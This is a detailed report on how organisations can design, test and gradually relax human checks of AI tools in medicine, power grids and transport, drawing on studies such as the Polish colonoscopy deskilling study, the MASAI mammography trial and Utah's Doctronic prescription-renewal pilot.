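An instruction to "review the AI's recommendation" leaves each checker to decide what a review involves. A written procedure should name each fact the checker must verify, the independent information to compare it with, and the result that requires a refusal. For a chemotherapy dose calculated by software, it might look like this, with limits chosen by the hospital's own pharmacists:

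| Fact to verify | Independent information | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's weight | Today's reading from the ward scales | Differs by more than 5% from the weight the software used |
| Kidney function | The laboratory's own report | No result from the last two days |
| Drug and treatment cycle | The oncologist's signed plan | Any difference from the plan |
| Earlier reactions | The patient | A reaction missing from the software's record |

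Missing evidence should be grounds for refusal. Otherwise a pharmacist in a hurry may assume that a missing blood test means there is no problem.

Filling in the table may also show that nobody can name independent information that would reveal the tool's most dangerous error, in which case a human check isn't enough.

A tool that only gives advice may not need a new procedure. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. An AI proposal to postpone a pump's maintenance would then need the same evidence and approval as an engineer's.

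### Who judges first

A checker can see the AI's answer straight away or only after committing to her own. Alternatively, she and the AI can answer separately, and someone else can compare their answers.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the first two arrangements, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags along with the image. The other eight saw the flags only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise. The first group agreed with 71% of the flags, and the second with 65%.

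On the findings that radiologists rarely dispute, participants who diagnosed first were correct more often than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings the two groups were about equally accurate, and with so few participants the small differences could be due to chance. The Milan mammography study also found only a modest benefit from judging first.

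The radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, equal to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. Judging first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore good advice. An organisation that chooses this sequence should require the checker to re-examine the evidence whenever she and the AI disagree, and to record why she kept or changed her answer.

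Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they use advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a substitute. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

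| Arrangement | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced the harm from wrong AI advice without making them less accurate overall. But when the advice was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so a short delay may be worth trying where it would take too long for people to give a full answer first. The benefit was clear only among people who enjoy mental effort. Trained professionals with more at stake could respond differently.

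Users' opinions are a poor guide to choosing a design. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) says the experiment showed that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The measured difference in preference was small (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) and could be due to chance. However, *To Trust or to Think* also found that participants who trusted the AI more followed its wrong advice more often.

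Having the person and the AI judge each case separately avoids anchoring altogether, but there must be a way to settle disagreements. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no decision, the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 5%, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 cases they would disagree on 680, which would go to a third person, and both would be wrong on only ten. If they relied on the same faulty sensor, both would be wrong in many more cases.

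The third person may also be biased against the AI, as clinicians in the Swedish screening trial seem to have been. Hiding which opinion came from the AI could reduce this bias.

Separate judgement is worth the extra work when a missed case is very harmful and the work can wait, as with screening images. Where time is short, a compromise may work better. A grid operator with seven minutes can't design her own switching plan before reading the AI's, but she can take 30 seconds to identify which line is overloaded, which alternatives exist and where crews are working. She can then compare the AI's plan with what she found.

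### What to show the checker

The way a screen presents uncertainty can matter more than the number. In the veterinary experiment, a red triangle appeared when the AI's confidence in a finding reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, 48% identified findings with a confidence of 60% to 65%, but only 20% identified those just below the threshold. The AI was almost equally confident in both groups, so most of the difference probably came from the triangle. A designer could avoid this by using graded colours or marking borderline cases as uncertain.

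Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage may not help either. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who also saw this figure when the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. A warning is more useful if it changes what the checker does. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that would alert the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low, leaving time to look for a remedy by hand.

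The tool should list any missing inputs next to its recommendation, in terms the checker can act on. For example, it should display "Breaker 4: no reading since 13:52" rather than "data quality: 94%", so that an operator knows what to phone about. If a missing input is essential, the tool should give no recommendation.

The AI's reasons are the riskiest thing to display, because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their results were no better than with the advice alone.

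*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model, and those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In the JAMA study of acute respiratory failure, explanations barely reduced the damage from biased advice.

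These results don't justify hiding all reasons, because a reason is useful when it states an assumption that the checker can test, such as "this plan assumes that breaker 4 is open". A fluent paragraph about why the plan is sensible gives her nothing to test. Before adopting a screen, the company should try it with and without the reasons and compare how often checkers catch wrong recommendations.

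The screen can also offer several options, as GridOptions does. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. This is plausible because operators have to compare the options to choose between them, but it won't help if every option is based on the same wrong reading.

### Refusals, second checkers and fallback

A checker must be able to refuse an output without a manager's permission and without being penalized for it. The penalty can be informal. If approving takes one click and refusing takes 20 minutes of paperwork, a tired operator has a reason to approve. So does an operator whose manager questions every refusal but no approvals.

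The organisation should judge a refusal by what the checker knew at the time. Suppose an operator refuses a switching plan because a crew doesn't answer the phone, and the crew turns out to have left an hour earlier. The plan was safe, but the company should record her refusal as correct because she followed the procedure. Managers should also examine a sample of approvals, including those that caused no harm.

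A second checker helps less than expected if both checkers look at the same screen. In the earlier example, 30% of an AI tool's errors come from a sensor that also feeds the checker's display, and she catches 60% of the rest, or 42% of all errors. The table shows what a second person would add if the two worked independently.

| Arrangement | Share of AI errors caught |
|---|---|
| One checker | 42% |
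| Second checker with the same display | 59% |
| Second checker with separate measurements | 77% |

The second person in the last row catches 60% of every kind of error, including the sensor faults. Even the 59% is optimistic, because a second checker who sees that a colleague has approved the plan may look less carefully. Each checker should decide before learning the other's answer.

A second checker also increases the number of correct outputs that are rejected. If either person can reject an output and each wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones, together they reject almost 2%. The organisation therefore gains most by giving the second person a different task, such as confirming the positions of crews while the first runs the simulation.

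Logs make it possible to find out later whether anyone checked. The AI Act requires some automatic logging, but a useful record goes further and includes the AI's inputs and output, the software version, what the checker saw and opened, how long she took, and what she decided and why. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the AI under an identity separate from any user's or machine's, so that investigators can tell which actions the AI took.

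The same agencies advise plants to update their existing safety and incident procedures with ways to bypass or replace the AI. Staff then have to practise them. For example, operators might need 12 minutes to find a remedy by hand, but the company has become used to running lines so close to their limits that only seven minutes remain. If the tool failed, the operators would run out of time. A drill in which the instructor switches off the tool without warning would reveal this, and the company could then keep larger margins or train its operators to work faster.

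The supplier's contract also matters for testing the check. CISA and ASD's ACSC want vendors to tell customers when they discover that an AI can give improper advice, and want operators to control when the AI's features are on. An operator who learns of a fault can then plant an example of it in the next test.

### Testing with planted errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners while they work. In threat image projection, software inserts a fake image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, then learns that it was a test. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could otherwise employ a screener for years without finding out whether they would notice one.

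An organisation can test a human check on AI by replacing some of the AI's correct outputs with wrong ones. The software must stop a planted error from taking effect even if the checker approves it. In a hospital, it must also remove the false finding before anyone else reads the patient's record. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. A simulator is usually safer for testing control-room staff, because a false plan during live operation could distract an operator from a real overload.

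The number of planted errors determines how much a good result shows. Suppose operators catch all 59 errors in a test. If their true detection rate were 95%, the chance of a perfect score would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

This is just under 5%, and would be smaller if their true rate were lower. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 95%. The number needed for another rate d is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(d), rounded up.

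| Detection rate to support | Planted errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If operators miss one error, the company needs 93 planted errors to support the same 95% claim, and if they miss two, it needs 124. It must decide in advance how many errors to plant and how many misses to allow, because a company that kept testing until it got a good result would eventually get one by luck. Even operators with a true detection rate of 99% would catch all 59 planted errors only about 55% of the time.

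Most of the human checks in published studies have detection rates well below 95%, so a first test will more often provide an estimate of the rate than proof it is high. If a team catches 36 of 60 errors, its detection rate is probably between about 47% and 71%. The company can put the lower figure into the break-even formula to see whether the check would still be worthwhile.

A result for a team doesn't apply to each of its members. If ten operators share the 59 errors, each faces about six, and catching all six supports a detection rate of only 60% for that operator. The same limit applies to each type of error. If 12 of the 59 errors are sensor faults, catching all 12 supports a detection rate of about 78% for sensor faults.

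The test must also include correct outputs, to measure the false override rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than 1%, the company needs to test 299 correct outputs without a false override.

Scoring a refusal can be hard when several answers are acceptable. Wenskovitch and colleagues faced this problem in their study of grid operators, because there is more than one way to prevent an overload. One of their measures adds up how far each part of the grid is outside its operating limits after the operator has acted, and another tracks how much the operator changed. Using these measures, a company could count a refusal as harmful only if the operator's alternative left the grid in a worse state than the AI's plan would have.

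### Why planted errors must resemble real ones

A test that uses only obvious errors is a poor measure of how well people catch subtle ones. The Strasbourg radiologists rejected false alarms about large calcium deposits three times as often as those about benign masses, so a hospital that tested them only with calcium errors would have greatly overestimated how well they caught false alarms about masses.

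The best source of planted errors is the tool's own record of mistakes. The company should copy these mistakes in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and include more examples of the most dangerous ones. Some planted errors must be omissions, such as a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked, because people often catch fewer of those.

A test error in the data should appear everywhere a real one would. If a breaker sensor fails, the AI, the operator's display and her simulation all receive the wrong breaker position. A test that changes only the AI's recommendation would leave the correct position on her screen, where she could easily spot the contradiction.

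People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a test in which half the outputs are wrong will exaggerate the detection rate. But realistic tests are slow. If the company plants one error in every 200 outputs, it needs 11,800 outputs to plant 59 errors. A radiologist who read 50 images a day would take 236 working days to get through them. The company could combine results from several people, or run a faster simulator test and treat its result as an upper estimate.

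When someone misses an error, a record of what they looked at could help show where the check went wrong. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, plan to record which screens grid operators open after a simulated event and compare them with the best sequence. One score divides the number of correct screens opened by the total number of correct, unnecessary and missing screens. Another measures how many of the correct screens were opened in the right order.

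Suppose the best sequence is alarms, network diagram, generation, voltages and crew list. An operator opens alarms, generation, network diagram, voltages and the weather. She has four correct screens, one unnecessary and one missing, so she scores 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Three of the four correct screens are in the right relative order, so she scores 75% for order. Her failure to open the crew list matters more than either score, because none of the other screens would have shown her that a crew was on the line.

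Training can then concentrate on what people missed. Fallon also proposes having operators sort and annotate examples that a tool classified correctly and incorrectly, so that they learn its typical mistakes. The Strasbourg radiologists had a short summary of their tool's typical mistakes, though their study can't show how much it contributed.

### Warning signs in service

A check that passes its first test can deteriorate as staff, software and conditions change. The organisation should decide in advance what level of each warning sign requires a response, and who can order it.

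| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff accept almost every output | Plant errors, and find out whether refusing is difficult or costly |
| Staff approve faster than they could read the evidence | Reduce each person's caseload, and require an entry from the independent source |
| Staff catch fewer planted errors | Retrain on the type they missed; suspend the tool if detection stays below the agreed minimum |
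| The number of alerts rises | Look for changes in the AI or its inputs, then remove useless alerts or add staff |
| Staff use the tool outside its operating domain | Switch to the fallback until someone has tested the tool in the new conditions |

A high acceptance rate is suspicious only after enough cases. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the checker in the earlier example should refuse about 2.2% of outputs. When checking normally, she would have an 11% chance of accepting 100 in a row and about a one in 60,000 chance of accepting 500. If she does accept 500 in a row, either she has stopped checking or the AI has become much more accurate, and planted errors can show which.

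Speed is often easier to interpret. If the required simulation takes two minutes and an operator approves a plan after 40 seconds, she can't have run it. But a slow approval doesn't prove she examined anything; she may have been on the phone. Requiring staff to type in a reading, such as the weight from the ward scales or the value on a second meter, gives better evidence, provided the software doesn't fill it in for them.

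Small falls in detection can be chance. If the number of planted errors caught drops from 54 to 51 out of 60, the company only needs to run another test. If it drops from 54 to 45, the company should investigate. Telling people to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. The company should first check whether the missed errors have something in common, such as a new screen layout that hides the evidence.

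When alerts increase, operators have less time for each one, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract them and can cause further mistakes. The increase may also be an early sign that the AI is drifting. The agencies suggest looking for outliers in a tool's predictions using statistical process control, a method factories use to detect unusual variation. A sudden fall in alerts needs the same attention, since the tool may have stopped detecting real problems.

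Software can block some uses outside the operating domain, for example by rejecting images from an untested scanner, but it can't recognise every new condition. Someone should therefore review the domain whenever the organisation's equipment, procedures or patients change, and after any event the designers hadn't considered.

### Performance without AI after colonoscopy tools arrived

Checkers need their own skills to recognise when an AI is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never acquire these skills, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of such skill loss among them.

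The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres then used the tool on some dates and not on others, as part of a randomised trial.

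The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the tool on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was higher than the 22.4% without it but no better than the 28.4% before it was introduced. A hospital that started measuring only after the introduction could have concluded that the AI was helping.

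The study was observational, and several objections to it are serious. The trial randomised the days on which doctors used AI, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

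The patients also differed, though Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, possibly in part because those rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In a later exchange of letters, the researchers said their work generated a hypothesis rather than proving one.

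*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss. But a Norwegian trial points in a different direction. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

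| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

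The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the tool is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI, but less so for one whose tool fails while staff still expect it to help.

### Keeping manual skill

In a letter that discusses the Polish study and shares its title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may simply practise some skills less and others more. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend practising regularly with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it.

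The measurements are clearly worthwhile, but the practice may not be enough by itself. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection rate without AI still appeared to fall. If that fall was real, working without the tool some of the time didn't prevent it. Practice sessions may need feedback on what the person missed. Another letter in the same exchange recommends that trainees have both sessions without AI and structured assessments.

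A checker who reaches her own answer before seeing the AI's gets some of this practice in her daily work. A grid operator who always starts from the tool's plan gets none, so she needs simulator sessions in which she finds remedies by hand. The company should compare her results with those it recorded before the tool arrived. If she can no longer find a safe remedy in the time available, she needs more training before she goes back to checking the AI's plans alone.

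## Reducing or removing the human check

Some AI systems in medicine and transport already act without a person approving each output. Their makers and users usually replace the check with other safeguards, such as a narrower task, a rule that sends doubtful cases to a specialist, or staff who can help remotely. An organisation that wants to do the same can relax its check in stages and use each stage to collect the evidence for the next.

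### Four stages

| Stage | What happens to the AI's output | Evidence for the next stage | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff work as before, and nobody acts on the output | The AI's error rate on the organisation's own cases, compared with the staff's | The AI misses dangerous cases that staff catch |
| Advice with full verification | A person checks every output | Enough checked cases to show that a defined group of outputs is safe without a check | A serious error of a kind that silent running didn't reveal |
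| Verification of selected cases | A person checks doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest | A low error rate in the sample, over a period that includes unusual conditions | A serious error in an unchecked case, or more errors in the sample |
| Autonomous operation within fixed limits | The output takes effect, and staff audit some of it later | None, but the audits continue | A harm that the limits should have prevented, or use outside them |

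Silent running puts no patient or passenger at risk, but it can't show how people will behave once they see the output. It also has to cover the task the AI will do. Before Utah let Doctronic renew prescriptions by AI, the company compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. According to the company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner, so the comparison was weak evidence for renewals.

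An organisation should name in advance the person who can order a return to an earlier stage with more human checking, and keep enough staff to carry it out. A hospital that has let half its radiologists go can't quickly restore a second reading. A major software update should also move the system back a stage, because its track record comes from the old version.

### How many clean cases are enough

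Serious harms are rare, so a short record without any proves little. The earlier calculation for planted errors also works here. After n cases without a serious harm, the highest true rate p that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Cases without a serious harm | The true rate could still be as high as |
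|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A clinic that uses a tool on 50 patients a day needs 60 working days to reach 3,000 cases and 600 days to reach 30,000. If one harm occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

The formula assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm that occurred. If reviewers catch only 60% of harms, the bound rises to 5 ÷ n, and 3,000 cases in which they found no harm rule out only rates above 1 in 600. The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

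### Selective checking and confident errors

At the third stage, the system handles high-confidence cases and passes the rest to a person. The checker described earlier catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 1% of correct ones. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, and 150 of those errors are among its 2,000 lowest-confidence outputs.

| Arrangement | AI errors that get through | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors |
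|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Check all 10,000 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Check the 2,000 least certain | 110 | 19 | 129 |

Selective checking gives the fewest errors here and takes a fifth of the work of a full check. The AI is wrong in one of every 160 confident outputs, which is below the break-even rate for this checker. But selective checking lets 30 more AI errors through than a full check does. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, a full check is better, with 898 units of harm compared with about 1,119 for selective checking.

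Sending only low-confidence cases to a human checker fails when the system is wrong but its confidence is high. The confidence score usually comes from the same model and data as the answer. A neural network can assign high confidence to its reading of an image from a scanner it was not trained on, and a false sensor reading can look normal. The checker never sees these errors and cannot tell from her caseload that they exist.

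Checking a random sample of the confident outputs gives some protection. If staff check 5% of the 8,000, they will normally find two or three errors. If a new scanner raised the error rate among these outputs to 5%, they would find about 20 and know that something had changed. By then, about 380 other errors would have taken effect. Fixed rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence, such as sending every image from an untested scanner to a person, can stop some of these errors in advance.

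### An eye test without an eye specialist

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI it had allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image. The device looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and the system reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with expert graders' judgements of separate, wider photographs taken by specialist photographers. In the 819 patients whose results the team could fully analyse, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had discussed with the FDA. Some of the team, including Abràmoff,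 worked for the manufacturer.

The system wrongly cleared 25 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease. It found every patient with the most advanced form, so a later test could probably have caught the disease in time for most of those it missed. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, so the share of missed patients was about four times as high in real clinics, where staff had only four hours of training and the reference photographs covered more of the retina.

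The device is used only to detect retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of it, and a specialist examines everyone it flags instead of checking every result. It gives no result when the photographs are too poor. This happened to 33 patients in the trial, ten of whom had retinopathy, so clinics must refer patients without a result rather than assume they don't have the disease. A clear result also does not rule out other eye diseases, and six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma received clear results.

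The manufacturer also took on a risk that usually falls on the doctor. Abramoff, Tobey and Char say in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that the creator of an autonomous system assumes medical liability. DAIC reported that IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. Insurance pays for harm after it happens, but it gives the company a financial reason to prevent harm.

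*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous readers increase throughput and access but lose the continual feedback that clinicians would supply. Specialists still see the false alarms, but a missed case may be discovered only when the patient's sight gets worse. A clinic could recover some of this feedback by sending a random sample of cleared photographs to a specialist.

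### One reader instead of two for mammograms

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

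ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Those figures don't show what happened to the women the programme sent home, so the researchers also had to count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman had joined.

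| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial randomised 105,934 women, but only about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group had interval cancers. These results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

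MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second reader in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't support dropping both readers, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also doesn't show what would happen in a country that already uses a single reader.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Some chest X-ray tools remove the human check for a small group of images. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for software that reports an X-ray by itself if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the others.

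In a 2023 paper in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial tool of this kind on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The tool flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, compared with 72% in the radiologists' original reports. But it achieved this by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it would have saved radiologists about 8% of their work.

Such a cautious threshold is a reasonable substitute for a human check, but the tool still cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal images, including one with a critical finding. Those ten were about one in 13 of the 130 images it cleared, a high share because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. The same tool would be safer for routine checks of healthy people, where it would also save more work.

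### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, is unusually explicit about how human review should decrease. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

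The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The AI compares the details with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician. It must refer cases with conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose. This rule is a stronger safeguard than the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, because the pharmacy records are independent of the AI. The system can't handle controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician.

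The case numbers are small for the range of drugs. The original list had 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, there would be an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Even 1,250 patients without a serious harm would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 1 in 400, and a clean record with vitamins is not evidence that flecainide renewals are safe. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for them.

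Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. This measure is lenient because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one of the two physicians had doubts. The reviewers also worked with the company and checked the AI's output rather than assessing each case independently. The state has begun an independent review.

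Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious, and a co-founder of Doctronic said that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would change the behaviour being tested, so renewals from before the change would no longer be good evidence about the additional cases the system would approve.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, mainly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about renewals that no physician would review. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

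Reducing the human check also shifts responsibility. The agreement leaves patients free to sue the company. Utah also agreed not to discipline clinicians who are only the named prescriber on a renewal, which seems fair because they never saw the case. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it wouldn't intervene.

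Utah's next pilot has even smaller stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for acne. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Five hundred cases without an error would rule out only error rates above 1 in 167. That uncertainty is easier to accept here because the app can choose only among eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are dryness, redness and peeling.

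### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi works in a fixed service area, can stop by itself and can get help from remote staff. Its operator also pays for the damage it causes, so insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on the operator's crash reports.

In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims, where they would have had about 26. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it isn't fully independent. Liability claims also leave out problems that injure nobody directly, such as taxis blocking a junction during a power cut.

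Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, but deaths are so rare that 25 million miles is too few to compare death rates. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the formula above, a fleet would need to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death, or about 375 million with one, to show that its rate is lower. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. The national average is also a poor comparison for taxis, because it includes fast rural roads where taxis seldom drive.

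Regulators can reverse a decision to remove the human check. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a safety driver on board, three weeks after one of the company's taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The second pilot normally checks the first pilot and the aircraft's automation, so this would remove a human check for hours at a time. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the idea for EASA in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using literature reviews, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

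Three tasks of the second pilot had no adequate replacement:

- Noticing that the other pilot is ill. In one simulation study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average. Sensors that track eyes or heart rate are less accurate, especially when someone is only partly impaired.
- Checking the other pilot's work. Software can do this for some predictable tasks, but otherwise the pilot has to check herself.
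- Helping in an emergency. A pilot who has just woken may need up to 35 minutes to recover fully.

The simulator flights didn't show that recent sleep had harmed the crews' performance. There were so few participants that this was weak evidence, and the researchers rightly gave more weight to earlier studies. They also couldn't judge some of the proposed support systems because the manufacturers hadn't supplied the details.

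The study put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the check, and they didn't meet it, though this doesn't prove that such flights would be dangerous. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend flights with a single pilot. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that the agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. The pilots' federation IFALPA doubts that the risks can ever be reduced to a tolerable level.

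### Does delay cost lives?

Supporters of faster automation argue that waiting for near-certainty also kills people. Kalra and Groves, of the RAND research institute, made this case for driverless cars in 2017. In their models, allowing cars only slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives over time than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The argument is sound if the cars really are slightly safer, but the smaller the safety advantage, the more miles of driving it takes to prove.

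The eye test is a stronger example. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found between 33% and 73% of cases. If 200 people have the eye disease and half of them see a specialist who finds 73% of cases, the specialist would identify 73 people. If all 200 took the AI test at their usual clinic and got a readable result, it would identify about 174. Requiring a specialist to check every photograph could leave many of them untested.

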